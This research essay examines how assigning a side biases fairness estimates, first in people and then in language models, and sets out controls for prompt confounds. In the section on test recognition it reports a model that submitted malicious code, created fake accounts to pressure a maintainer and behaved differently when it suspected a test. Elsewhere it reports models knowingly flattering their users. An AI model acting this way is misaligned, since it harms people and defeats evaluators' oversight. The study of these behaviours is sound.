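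The petitioner's lawyers predicted a win for the petitioner 50 percent of the time, the justices 40 percent and the respondent's lawyers 20 percent. The 30-point gap between the two sets of lawyers has a margin of error of 11 points, and it went in the same direction in every semester. The justices are close to the neutral baseline that the 1993 study lacked, although they had just heard both sides argue, which a neutral reader of a case file has not. Measured against their predictions, 10 points of the gap are on the petitioner's side and 20 on the respondent's, though the data can't rule out an even split. Spamann adds that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70 percent of the students being unbiased.

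Students in the first semester learned their role five days before the argument, and the others less than an hour before it. The gap was 29 points for the first group and about 30 for the others. Spamann takes this to show that the bias arises quickly. The early group knew their side before they read the leading cases on insider trading, whereas the others had read and discussed those cases in class before they had a side, and read only the short description of *Newman* afterward. If partisan reading of the law caused much of the bias, the early group should therefore have had the larger gap.

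This comparison is suggestive at best. Spamann did not assign the semesters at random, and the first group also received a much longer extract from the court's decision. The margin of error on the gap was 26 points, so the true gap could be from 3 to 55 points.

Before the survey in the last two semesters, half the students saw a message reminding them that they had been advocates and were now giving an opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points, again give or take 26, among students who saw the message, and 31 among students who learned their role in class and saw no message. These figures could easily have arisen even if the reminder halved the bias, but they make it unlikely that a single sentence eliminates it.

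### Arguing for a side and then stepping back

Spamann's students made their predictions after arguing, and Engel and Glöckner's after drafting a pleading, so advocacy itself might have shifted their predictions. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, examined people who have to be partisan in one task and impartial in the next.

In the main experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. All four read the same material. The agents gave their principals advice that both principals would see, then wrote a private valuation for the experimenter alone, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents whose private valuations came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.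 The private valuations averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents.

Whether agents earned a share of their principal's gains, hoped for future business or got a fixed fee made no significant difference to their private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee had nothing to gain by favouring their principal and something to lose, so their shift was "self-serving" only in the sense that it served their assigned side. The agents knew their role had affected them but underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, when on average they were $4.2 million below the experts.

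Moore and colleagues discuss several explanations:

- Agents who read the material as partisans may be unable to undo that reading later, which is the biased-reading view.
- The arguments that agents have just made may come to mind more easily than the arguments against them.
- Agents may bring their beliefs into line with what they have said in public, since the alternative is to think of themselves as hypocrites.
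- Agents may not have changed their beliefs at all, and may only have felt obliged to repeat in private what they had said in public.

The experiment can't separate these, because every agent took a role, read, advised and judged in that order. The litigation experiments help a little, because participants in the 1993 study wrote down their estimates before they had bargained or argued with anyone, and the two sides' estimates still differed widely. Advocacy therefore can't be necessary for the bias, though it may add to it.

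### When the prediction gap closes and the fairness gap stays

Paese and Yonker's result concerns fairness, whereas the studies by Engel and Glöckner and by Spamann mostly measured predictions. Stark and Milyavsky's 468 law students, who learned their side before reading, made both kinds of judgment. Listing the weaknesses of their case changed the prediction gap from $8,172 to −$3,065, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the fairness gap fell only from $16,351 to $15,684.

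Stark and Milyavsky read the students' lists and judged that most had taken the task seriously, so ignoring the unwelcome facts can't be the whole explanation. The students had written those facts down in their own words, and they changed their predictions of what a judge would do but not their views of what was fair. This conflicts with a remark by the 1995 team, which Stark and Milyavsky quote, that people base their predictions of a judge's behaviour on their own views of what is fair. If they did, the gap in predictions and the gap in fairness judgments should have moved together.

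The shift also varied with a student's need for cognitive closure, a questionnaire measure of how strongly someone prefers a definite answer to an ambiguous one. Averaged over the two questions, the side gap was about $14,000 larger for each additional point on the six-point scale. The students' scores were close together, so a typical difference between two students would correspond to a gap roughly $6,000 larger.

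Stark and Milyavsky suspect, but did not test, that fairness estimates need a different remedy, in which lawyers imagine the case from the opponent's position. For instance, a defence lawyer might be asked why an honest plaintiff would wait two months before seeing a doctor.

### What each explanation predicts for a late role

On both views, the gap should be largest when participants learn their role before reading the file. The views differ on how long an experimenter must withhold the role to prevent the bias. If the bias arises during reading, waiting until participants have finished the file can prevent most of it, but if it arises during judgment, the experimenter has to wait until they have written down a figure.

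| Explanation | Gap expected in role-after-reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biased reading | Little or none | Paese and Yonker found a significant gap in fairness judgments |
| Choice of a convenient fairness rule | Nearly as large as role-first for fairness estimates, small for award predictions | Stark and Milyavsky's two gaps came apart, but their students knew their side while reading |
| Coherence | Smaller than role-first, and concentrated among undecided readers | The order of Paese and Yonker's results fits, but the prediction about undecided readers remains untested |
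| Effects of one's own advocacy | None until the participant has argued | The 1993 litigants had a gap before they argued |

Among these experiments, only Paese and Yonker's assigned the role after participants had read the materials but before they made their judgments, so the evidence that a late role biases fairness judgments comes mainly from one study, with some indirect support from Stark and Milyavsky. The evidence for award predictions is even weaker. Engel and Glöckner, Spamann, and Moore and colleagues all found biased predictions or valuations in people who were trying to be accurate, but they all assigned the role before participants saw the case materials.

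Spamann acknowledges this, and suggests that students who had first approached the case neutrally might have formed more neutral expectations and kept them. Practising lawyers rarely start out neutral, since they usually hear about a case only after one side has hired them.

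## The view that a language model's shift comes from the prompt

The only difference between a language model on Jones's side and the same model on Johnson's side is some text in the context, so in one sense any gap between their answers comes from the prompt. The dispute is over whether that text biased the model's judgment or was a request for a different answer.

### Advocates and mimics

"You represent Jones" is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. This one has no exception for when the next message asks what a neutral third party would find fair. The model is then instructed both to serve Jones and to be neutral, and a figure somewhat above the neutral baseline is a sensible compromise. If this advocacy explanation is right, the model would give the neutral figure to anyone who clearly suspended the role.

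The imitation explanation accounts for the shift without assuming a duty to the client. Models learn to continue text by training on a great deal of it, including demand letters and court filings in which plaintiffs' lawyers call large sums fair and defendants' lawyers call small ones fair. A prompt about representing a plaintiff makes the model more likely to write as plaintiffs' lawyers do, with their high figures as well as their vocabulary.

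An experimenter can partly separate these explanations by adding a sentence such as "For this question you are not acting for anyone." If the model was answering as an advocate, the gap should close. The gap may stay open if the model was imitating litigants, because the courtroom vocabulary is still in the context, or if the role biased the judgment itself, as it did among Engel and Glöckner's interns after they had handed in their pleadings. Replacing "plaintiff" and "defendant" with "Party 1" and "Party 2" should then shrink the gap if it comes from imitation.

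There is some evidence against simple versions of both explanations, that the model is serving a client and that it is acting out a character. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four older models, including GPT-4o, to divide goods fairly among several people. All four models gave different answers when they were among the recipients, although they had no client to serve. Humans' answers did not change significantly. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, told models that they were "a selfish person who only cares about their own well-being", or a generous one. If models simply acted out the character they were given, the selfish one should have been harder to satisfy. Neither instruction consistently raised or lowered how often the models accepted their share as fair.

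### Personas against payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) provides some evidence that the shift comes from the prompt. In its game about climate policy, one model played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, each choosing between two actions. The experiment varied whether the agents received personas (short descriptions of their identity and motives) and whether they saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices.

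In 12 of the 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured an outcome in which the factory pollutes, the government doesn't regulate, the activist doesn't campaign and the citizen buys the cheap product. That outcome was a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. Agents with personas almost never reached it, even with the full payoff table in their prompts. With the table but no personas, Qwen-32B reached it in 90 percent of 60 runs and Qwen-7B in 65 percent. Llama-8B and Mistral-7B did not reach it in any condition.

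If a short description of an activist can outweigh a table of payoffs, then a sentence about representing Jones could plausibly outweigh a request for neutrality. Wording mattered too, since seven versions of the personas with the same payoffs produced an average of between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario, and sometimes as many as five.

This evidence has serious limits. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested only models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The measure is also sensitive to one agent's behaviour. The selfish outcome required all four agents to cooperate, so a single activist who campaigned was enough to prevent it.

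Agents without personas did not simply follow the payoffs either. In the 41 scenarios where the payoffs favoured the environmentally friendly outcome, Qwen-32B without a persona reached it in 96.1 percent of runs when the payoffs were hidden and in 16.6 percent when they were visible. So the study supports the claim that how a problem is presented can decide a small model's answer. It provides much weaker evidence about whether a role makes a model partisan, since the personas mostly pushed these agents towards cooperation.

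### Does the cause matter?

One can reply that a gap between the two sides' answers to the same neutral question matters whatever its cause. Suppose two insurers use the same model to negotiate, and each agent consults its own private estimate before accepting an offer. A large enough gap between the estimates can cause an impasse, whether it comes from advocacy, imitation or biased judgment. An adviser who calls $45,000 fair when neutral readers would say $30,000 also serves clients badly, because they may turn down a good offer.

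This reply is good but incomplete. In many deployments the prompt contains the sentence "You represent Jones", so users will encounter any effect that sentence has.

The reply depends, however, on the agent acting on its estimate. If the model gave the figure only as a bargaining position, and would abandon it once released from the role, the figure may have little to do with the offers the model accepts. An experimenter can test whether the private estimates predict impasse, as they did for the litigants in the 1993 experiment.

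The reply also fails when the gap comes from something that is in the prompt only because the experimenter put it there. If a stray dollar figure in the plaintiff's instructions causes the gap, the gap is evidence about those instructions. The cause also affects the remedy, because a developer can easily delete a bad sentence, while a bias that survives every rewording would probably need further training. So the reply justifies reporting a gap for the prompt that produced it, but claiming that a model judges fairness in favour of its side requires ruling out prompt confounds, which are features of the prompt that differ between conditions and change the estimate for a reason other than the assigned side.

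### Orders to win, and sympathetic descriptions

The simplest confound is an objective that the experimenter attaches to the role, such as "You represent Jones. Recover as much money for him as you can" for the plaintiff's side and "Pay as little as you can" for the defendant's. A model that reports a high figure after reading the plaintiff's prompt is arguably following instructions.

The control assigns the side in bare terms ("You have been assigned to the plaintiff") and puts any objective in a separate condition. Comparing the two conditions shows how much of the gap the objective contributes. The prompt can also say, "Your client wants your honest estimate of what a neutral third party would call fair, and the other side will never see it." This gives even a loyal advocate a reason to report the neutral figure, so any gap that remains is hard to attribute to advocacy.

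Descriptions of the parties can have the same effect without any instruction. "You represent Jones, a young father hurt in a crash" and "You represent Johnson, the driver" both assign a side, but only the first describes the party in a way that invites sympathy. Models respond to such details. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models awarded plaintiffs more when the defendant was a prestigious company, from about 1.46 times as much for ChatGPT 5 Thinking to 3.07 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

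A description in the shared case file is less of a problem because both sides read it, but it can still change the size of the gap. If describing the defendant as wealthy multiplies every estimate by 1.46, a gap of $10,000 becomes $14,600. Experimenters who compare gaps across cases should therefore also express each gap as a share of the neutral baseline.

The obvious control is to give the players neutral names. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), a framework for running games between AI agents, called them "agent1" and "agent2" and varied their personalities separately, so that a name could not suggest a personality.

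### Fair to whom?

The prompt "What settlement would be fair to you?", given to Jones's agent, leaves out the neutral standpoint used in the litigation experiments. The two sides may therefore be answering different questions, and both answers may be right.

Han and colleagues measured how much such wording matters by giving models problems that 150 people had already answered. In each problem, four pirates divide ten items of treasure. The model plays one of the pirates and learns what each item is worth to it and which items it gets. In some versions, the question was whether the pirate found its share acceptable. In others, the pirate could keep its share or swap with someone else, and Han and colleagues counted refusing to swap as judging the share fair.

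| | Share judged fair, "acceptable" question | Share judged fair, "swap" question |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

Changing the question cut the rate by more than half for people and for Phi-4, made no significant difference for GPT-5.6-Terra, and raised it for DeepSeek-R1. Part of this is unsurprising, because the swap question measures greed as well as fairness. A pirate can think a share fair and still prefer someone else's. But replacing "acceptable" with "fair" also lowered ratings, as did asking about the whole "allocation" instead of the pirate's "share", although the advanced reasoning models were less sensitive to the first of these edits.

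Han and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of three models, which mostly considered their own payoff when asked about swapping but were more likely to apply a rule when asked about acceptability, such as whether they had received a quarter of the total value. This suggests that the models' standard of fairness depended on the question. Similarly, Jones's agent might consider the client's interest when the wording is "fair to you" and the merits when it is "fair to a neutral third party". This is an extrapolation, since all the judgments in Han and colleagues' study were first-person.

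The control is to ask both sides the same question, including the same request for a neutral standpoint, and to repeat the experiment with two or three paraphrases. A gap that appears under only one paraphrase is mostly due to its wording.

### Anchors

An anchor is a number that shifts later estimates towards it, even when it is uninformative. The $100,000 that Jones claims is an obvious candidate in the litigation file.

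A simple model shows what such a number can do. Let E be the estimate the model would otherwise give, A the anchor, and w the weight that the anchor gets:

estimate = (1 − w)E + wA

Suppose w is 0.2 and the model would otherwise estimate $30,000 from either side. If only the plaintiff's instructions repeat the claim ("Your client is seeking $100,000"), the plaintiff's estimate rises to $44,000 while the defendant's stays at $30,000. This difference in instructions alone creates a $14,000 gap between the sides, about as large as the prediction gap in the 1993 study.

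An anchor that both sides see works the other way. The wA terms cancel when we subtract, which leaves

side gap = (1 − w)(P − D)

so a true gap of $15,000 shows up as $12,000. The $100,000 claim can therefore create a gap or hide part of one, depending on who reads it.

Early offers are a more serious problem, because each agent has its own opening position in its context. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had frontier models bargain with copies of themselves over the price of an item, 100 times per model. The item cost the seller between 20 and 40 units and was worth between 60 and 80 to the buyer, and the seller always spoke first. After prices were rescaled so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 the buyer's value, the opening offer had a rank correlation with the final price of about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

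They read this correlation as strong anchoring, but their rescaling could produce part of it by itself. Opening offers clustered heavily on 50, whatever the seller's cost. If every game opened at 50 and closed at 45, the final price would never vary, yet the rescaled opening offer and final price would still correlate positively because both depend on the same cost and value. To isolate anchoring, an experimenter would have to set the opening offer at random.

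It's safer to ask for the fairness estimate before any offer, state the claim once in the shared file, and keep every other dollar figure out of the role instructions. Running the case with different claims, for example $60,000 and $150,000, would show how far the claim moves each side. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with low confidence were open to anchors even when their answers were accurate. These precautions therefore matter in a litigation experiment, which needs a case on which a model should have low confidence.

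### When the user is the party

In chat products the person asking is often the person with the claim, as in "I'm the motorcyclist in this case. What would a fair settlement be?" A high figure might then come from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users. Sycophancy is common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did. Researchers also test for it with role reversal. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 1,591 conflicts, each told once by each party, and counts how often a model tells both narrators that they were not at fault.

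The best-controlled evidence comes from *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, about matters such as dirty dishes and inheritances, with an account from each party. The model saw both accounts in full and had to say whom it sided with. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed.

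Swapping the labels moved support for the same party by an average of 16.1 logits in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A 9.3-logit swing centred on even odds would take a model from about 99 percent in favour of one party to about 99 percent in favour of the other. Despite its large average shift, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of the disputes.

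Telling a model not to be sycophantic is a poor control. When Christian and Mazor tried it, GPT-4.1 became biased against the user by 5.9 logits, while Qwen still overwhelmingly favoured the user. Asking a fresh copy of the model about "Person D" and "Person Q", with nothing to show which was the user, worked. An experimenter can use this blinded copy to obtain a neutral baseline.

The models did not always adopt the blinded copy's verdict when they received it. GPT-4.1 adopted it 83 percent of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. For the side gap, this means a model can have the neutral answer in its context and still give a skewed one.

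To separate sycophancy from the effect of the assigned side, an experimenter can vary the user and the client independently, so that Jones's agent sometimes has Johnson as its user. The agent's estimate is sycophantic if it favours the user rather than the client. A simpler method is to have a neutral administrator ask every question. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) supports this precaution, because the seven models it tested judged the same acts differently when replying to the user than when assessing the acts independently.

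### Even splits and round numbers

Other features of a test can hide a real shift by pulling the model toward the same answer on both sides. Suppose the prompt is "Jones wants $100,000 and Johnson says he owes nothing. What is fair?" A model may answer $50,000 from either side without weighing the evidence, because half is a conventional compromise and $50,000 is a round number.

In Ríos and colleagues' games, sellers with quite different costs kept opening at 50 or another multiple of 5, which suggests that models can have a strong bias toward round numbers. If a model rounds to the nearest $10,000, estimates of $31,000 and $34,000 both become $30,000, and the difference is lost. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference, since $34,000 and $36,000 become $30,000 and $40,000. These errors tend to cancel when the answers vary from run to run and the experimenter uses many cases, but they can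 dominate a test with one case and a model that nearly always gives the same reply.

A claim for an unusual amount, such as $87,300, helps to show when a model is simply halving the claim, because answers clustered at $43,650 are very unlikely to have another cause. The experimenter should look at the full spread of answers as well as the average.

Offering a model a menu of amounts may change its judgment. Hosseini and Khanna found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely produced the most equal division when they had to devise one, but consistently chose it from a list.

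### Cases that are too clear

If Johnson had run a red light in front of ten witnesses, advocates for either side would probably name similar figures, so a model could show no side gap on this case and a large one on another. The 1993 team chose an ambiguous case for this reason, but a case that is ambiguous to students may be clear to a model, so the experimenter has to check that the model also finds it ambiguous.

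For *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had GPT-5.4 write 500 criminal cases in which the defendant could plausibly claim a justification such as self-defence, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models then decided each case, with each model playing 12 jurors with different politics. Each juror saw four versions of the case, covering two kinds of defendant, each with and without a statement from the defendant. This produced 960 verdicts per case. On average, the most common verdict in a case received 64.5 percent of the 960, and the verdicts were unanimous in only three cases.

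This check is useful but somewhat generous. The jurors' politics and the defendants' backgrounds also varied, so some of the disagreement came from these differences rather than the evidence. Jurors could also choose among several charges, which leaves more room to disagree than a choice between guilty and not guilty.

For a settlement case, the equivalent would be to collect baseline dollar figures from several models, with no roles or personas, and look at how widely they spread. If they all fall within $2,000 of each other, the case is too clear. This check should come before anyone looks at the gaps between sides, because selecting only the cases that show a gap guarantees that the experiment will find one.

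### Lists of weaknesses and unnoticed roles

Prompt writers often add a line such as "Before you answer, list the main weaknesses in each side's case." A similar exercise removed most of the gap in award predictions in the 1997 litigation experiment. An experimenter who includes the line by default may therefore be measuring a bias that the prompt has already reduced. Leaving the line out of the main condition and testing it separately controls for this. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may list the weaknesses without being asked, so the experimenter should save those steps and note how often this happens.

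A gap can also disappear because the assigned role had no effect on the model. "You represent Johnson" is one short sentence beside a long case file, and its effect may depend on where it appears in the prompt. If the role has no effect in 30 percent of runs and the rest show a gap of $10,000, the average gap is only $7,000.

In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's results, Llama-8B behaved almost identically with and without a persona, and it is hard to tell why from the answers alone. The model may have ignored the persona, or its default may have been so strong that the persona had nothing left to change.

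Asking the model "Which party, if any, do you represent?" settles part of this question by showing whether it registered its role. The experimenter should ask this in a copy of the context after the estimate, since asking earlier would remind the model of its role. If many runs fail the check, rewriting the prompt and starting again is better than discarding the failures. The model may register one side's role more easily than the other's, and the remaining runs would then no longer be comparable between sides.

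### Recall of the published case

The Jones and Johnson file is famous in its field, and the judge's award of $30,560 has been in print since 1993. A model trained on papers that report the award could predict that figure whichever side it was assigned, which would make the gap in award predictions zero. The fairness gap might also shrink if the remembered award acts as an anchor. But recall could instead produce a gap, because a model that has learned the finding that plaintiffs name higher figures may reproduce that pattern.

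The experimenter can directly test whether a model remembers the case by asking, in a fresh context without the file, "What did the judge award in the Jones v. Johnson bargaining experiments?" The experimenter can also search the answers for exactly $30,560. Neither test rules out memory of the case, since a model may use a fact that it fails to state when asked.

Changing the names and amounts only partly solves the problem. Stark and Milyavsky raised every sum by half, which would make the award $45,840, but the accident and the arguments stayed recognisable. A newly written case that has passed the disputability check is a better control.

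### Recognising the test

When a model playing the lawyer for a Mr Jones is privately asked about a neutral third party, the question looks much like a psychology experiment. If the model treats it as one, it may give the same careful figure whichever side it is assigned, then behave differently in a real negotiation.

A related problem has come up in cybersecurity testing. In July 2026, during a test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later replayed the scenario with several models and reported that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested (AISI, 2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic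 disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. The same doubt would apply if a new model had a smaller side gap than its predecessor.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the incident, shows that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model's statement that it is in a test is therefore weak evidence about why it acted as it did.

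Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same seems right for a side gap, which still needs explaining even if the model has called the exercise a test. Finding no gap in such runs shows little.

The most practical control is to present the case as ordinary work ("Attached is the file for claim 20714. Please draft the settlement memo"), with the fairness question as one item among several. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models could tell transcripts of the evaluation from transcripts of real use, and found that they could not do so reliably. An experimenter could run the same check on settlement memos before trusting a finding of no gap.

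### Confounds and controls

| Feature of the test | Direction of error | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to maximise recovery | Creates a gap | Assign the side in bare terms and test the objective separately |
| Sympathetic description of one party | Creates a gap, or rescales it if both sides read it | Use neutral names and identical descriptions |
| "Fair to you" | Creates a gap | Ask both sides for a neutral third party's view, in several paraphrases |
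| Claim or offer as an anchor | Creates a gap if one side sees it, shrinks it if both do | State the claim once in the shared file, vary it, and ask before any offer |
| User who is the party | Creates a gap | Have a neutral administrator ask, or vary user and client independently |
| Even splits and round numbers | Usually hides a gap | Use awkward sums and many cases, and inspect the spread of answers |
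| Facts too clear to dispute | Hides a gap | Check the spread of neutral baselines first |
| Request to list weaknesses | Hides a gap | Leave it out of the main condition |
| Role that did not register | Hides a gap | Ask which party the model represents, after the estimate |
| Recall of the published case | Usually hides a gap | Write a new case, and test for recall of $30,560 |
| Recognition of a test | Usually hides a gap | Embed the question in realistic work, and check whether models can spot the test |

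## What role timing changes when the reader is a language model

Students who learn their side before reading the case file know it while they read. A language model gets its role as text in the same prompt as the case file, so an experimenter can change only where in the prompt the role appears. Whether moving the role has a similar effect depends on how the model processes the prompt.

### From left to right

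Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates it in a series of layers. At each layer, attention lets the vector take in information from earlier tokens. The model stores a key and a value for every token. The value holds the information, and the key indexes what kind of information it is. For a later token, the model forms a query and compares it with the stored keys to find the most relevant values.

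Information flows only forwards. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this constraint as

h(t) = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

where the x's are tokens and h(t) is the model's internal state at token t. Later tokens can read this state but can't change it.

If "You represent Jones" comes before the file, the model's encoding of every token in the file can depend on that sentence. The passage about Johnson's drinking, for example, may be encoded differently for each side. If the role comes after the file, the file's encoding is the same for both sides, and an experimenter could compute it once and use it for both. Any side gap must then arise in the tokens after the file, which are the role, the question and the model's reply.

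Ok and Lee's experiments show that this constraint can strongly affect answers. They gave 21 small models reading-comprehension questions with four options and varied where the passage appeared. The models averaged 69 percent correct when the passage came before the question and options, and 55 percent when it came after them. When the passage came last, the models encoded the options before they had seen it, and did about as well as with no passage. Models whose tokens can attend in both directions had almost no gap.

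This is only indirect evidence about roles, because a passage contains the answer to its question, whereas a one-sentence role may barely change how a model encodes a medical record. Putting the role first allows the model to encode the record in a biased way, but doesn't make that likely.

The argument does not apply to every architecture either. Ok and Lee also tested Dream, a diffusion language model that refines blocks of text in both directions, and found almost no gap. In a model like that, the role might influence how the facts are processed even when it comes last.

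### Looking back at the file

Someone who learns their side after handing back the file has to rely on memory, but a model still has the whole file in its context and attends to it again for every token it writes. Its attention queries come after the role, so they can depend on it. Jones's agent might draw more on the evidence about drinking, and Johnson's agent more on the evidence that Jones was careless, even though both agents have identical encodings of the two passages. A late role therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral judgment.

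When a model reasons before answering, a role assigned late in the prompt has more opportunities to affect the answer, because every reasoning token comes after the role and can attend to the whole prompt. In Ok and Lee's tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points in the small models, and from 11.8 to 2.0 points in Gemini 3 Flash.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, found something similar when they included each prompt twice, so that every part of it could attend to every other part. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and never fell significantly. When they asked the models to reason step by step, repetition made no significant difference in 22 of 28 tests. They expected this, since reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt.

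If a model copies or paraphrases the case file in its reasoning after learning its role, it reads the new version already knowing its role. A reasoning model may therefore show similar gaps whether it gets its role before or after the file, even if reading in a role does bias it. Experimenters should run both orders with reasoning on and off, where the provider allows it, and check that their software doesn't repeat the file after the role.

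A model's judgment can change because of how it encodes a text or how it later retrieves information from it, and it isn't obvious in advance which is responsible. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines changes that come from post-training, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For judgments about who wrote a text, much of the change occurred at positions after the text, where the model retrieves the information it needs to answer. For negated statements in a model called OLMo 2, most of the change was in the encoding of the statement itself, even when the statement came before the question. Training is a much larger intervention than a sentence about a client, but the finding suggests that the source of a change could vary by model and task.

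### How a persona acts inside a model

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, looked for the parts of a model that respond to an assigned identity. They used activation patching, which means running a model on two slightly different prompts, copying one component's output from the first run into the second, and seeing how the answer changes. A large change suggests that the component carries information that differs between the prompts.

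Poonia and Jain's prompts told small models to answer exam questions as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student", so the prompts differed by only a word or so. They selected questions that a model answered correctly under one persona and incorrectly under another. In the main model, Llama 3.2 1B, the early layers that process each token separately and the attention layers in the middle mattered most. Patching the first of these early layers at the persona word alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position. They conclude that the early layers enrich the meaning of the persona word and the middle attention layers then use it to shape the answer.

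Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied longer personas, such as an engineer or a doctor. Words typical of the persona appeared in 16 of 24 replies with the persona in the prompt and in 1 of 24 without it. Subtracting the persona's contribution from the model's state at the last token of the prompt reduced the count only from 16 to 15. Xu infers that the model keeps attending to the persona text as it writes.

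If the same is true of "You represent Jones", a role stated before the file can influence the judgment directly, as well as through how the model encodes the facts. The role-first gap would then be r + j, as in people, where r is what the role adds to the gap during reading and j is what it adds during judging.

Both studies used models with at most 3 billion parameters, and both put the persona before the task, so they don't show what happens when the persona comes after it. The effects on exam answers were also tiny. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.0027 lower with negative personas, such as "bad student", than with positive ones.

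### Agents that keep only their notes

Some agents are more like people, because they read a long document in pieces and keep only notes. *Realize What Matters* (2026) describes one called MemAgent. For each chunk of text, the model receives the question, its current notes and the new chunk, and rewrites the notes. After the last chunk, it answers from the question and the final notes alone.

An agent like this can permanently lose a fact. Ji, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *MemReread*, point out that early facts often look irrelevant until a later passage shows why they matter, and by then the agent has discarded them. Letting a small model reread the document when its notes were insufficient raised its average accuracy on multi-step questions from 47 to 58 percent. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, describe a similar problem in agents that save information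 before they know what task it will serve. These agents lose useful details, and errors can stay in their memory for a long time.

With chunks of 5,000 tokens, the size Ji and colleagues used, the Jones file would take about three rounds of note-taking. An agent that knows it represents Jones might leave the weaknesses of his medical claim out of its notes in the second round, and then couldn't look them up when asked for a fair settlement.

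Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, provide some evidence that roles affect summaries in this way. They had two models summarise 200 Swiss court rulings, either with no role or as a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one of the parties. Summaries written as a party's lawyer included fewer of the relevant facts than those written as a judge or with no role. Three legally trained readers rated a sample of summaries from ten cases. They considered all the summaries that OpenAI's o1 wrote as a defence lawyer favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those it wrote as a prosecutor.

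The study doesn't show that the role alone caused the selection, because the prompts for lawyers asked for arguments supporting the client and rebuttals of the other side. An automatic measure, the share of favourable facts a summary included minus the share of unfavourable ones, also gave a weaker result than the human readers did. With two models as evaluators, the defence summaries scored 0.012 and 0.041, slightly lower than the 0.047 and 0.048 for summaries with no role. The lawyers' summaries clearly left out more, but it is less clear that the omissions favoured their side.

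Notes make it easier to separate reading from judging with language models than with people. The experimenter can have one agent take notes as Jones's representative and another as Johnson's, then give each set to a fresh copy of the model that has no role. Any gap between the copies' estimates must come from the notes, but omitted facts may not be the reason, since a copy could work out whose notes it has and answer accordingly. This is less likely if the notes are a bare list of facts than if they are a page of argument.

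### Three orders, two subtractions

For a model with the full file in its context, each order fixes what can depend on the side:

| Order | Prompt up to the estimate | Can the encoding of the facts depend on the side? | Side gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-first | Role, file, question | Yes | r + j |
| Role-after-reading | File, role, question | No | j |
| Role-after-judging | File, question | No | Zero, apart from sampling noise |

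The role-after-reading gap gives j, and the role-first gap minus the role-after-reading gap gives r. The 1995 litigation experiment had no role-after-reading order, so it measured only r + j.

In role-after-judging, the prompts for Jones's agent and Johnson's agent are identical up to the estimate, so the average estimate is the neutral baseline, as it was for the late group in 1995. It's still worth running the two sides separately through the same software, because a larger gap between their estimates than chance would produce would indicate a mistake, such as a file name that reveals the client or a change of model between batches.

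Always choosing the most probable token doesn't entirely remove the noise from a model's answers. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5-27B this way on multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. When Ni reran the same prompt on questions the model had got right, the model gave a wrong answer 5.2 percent of the time.

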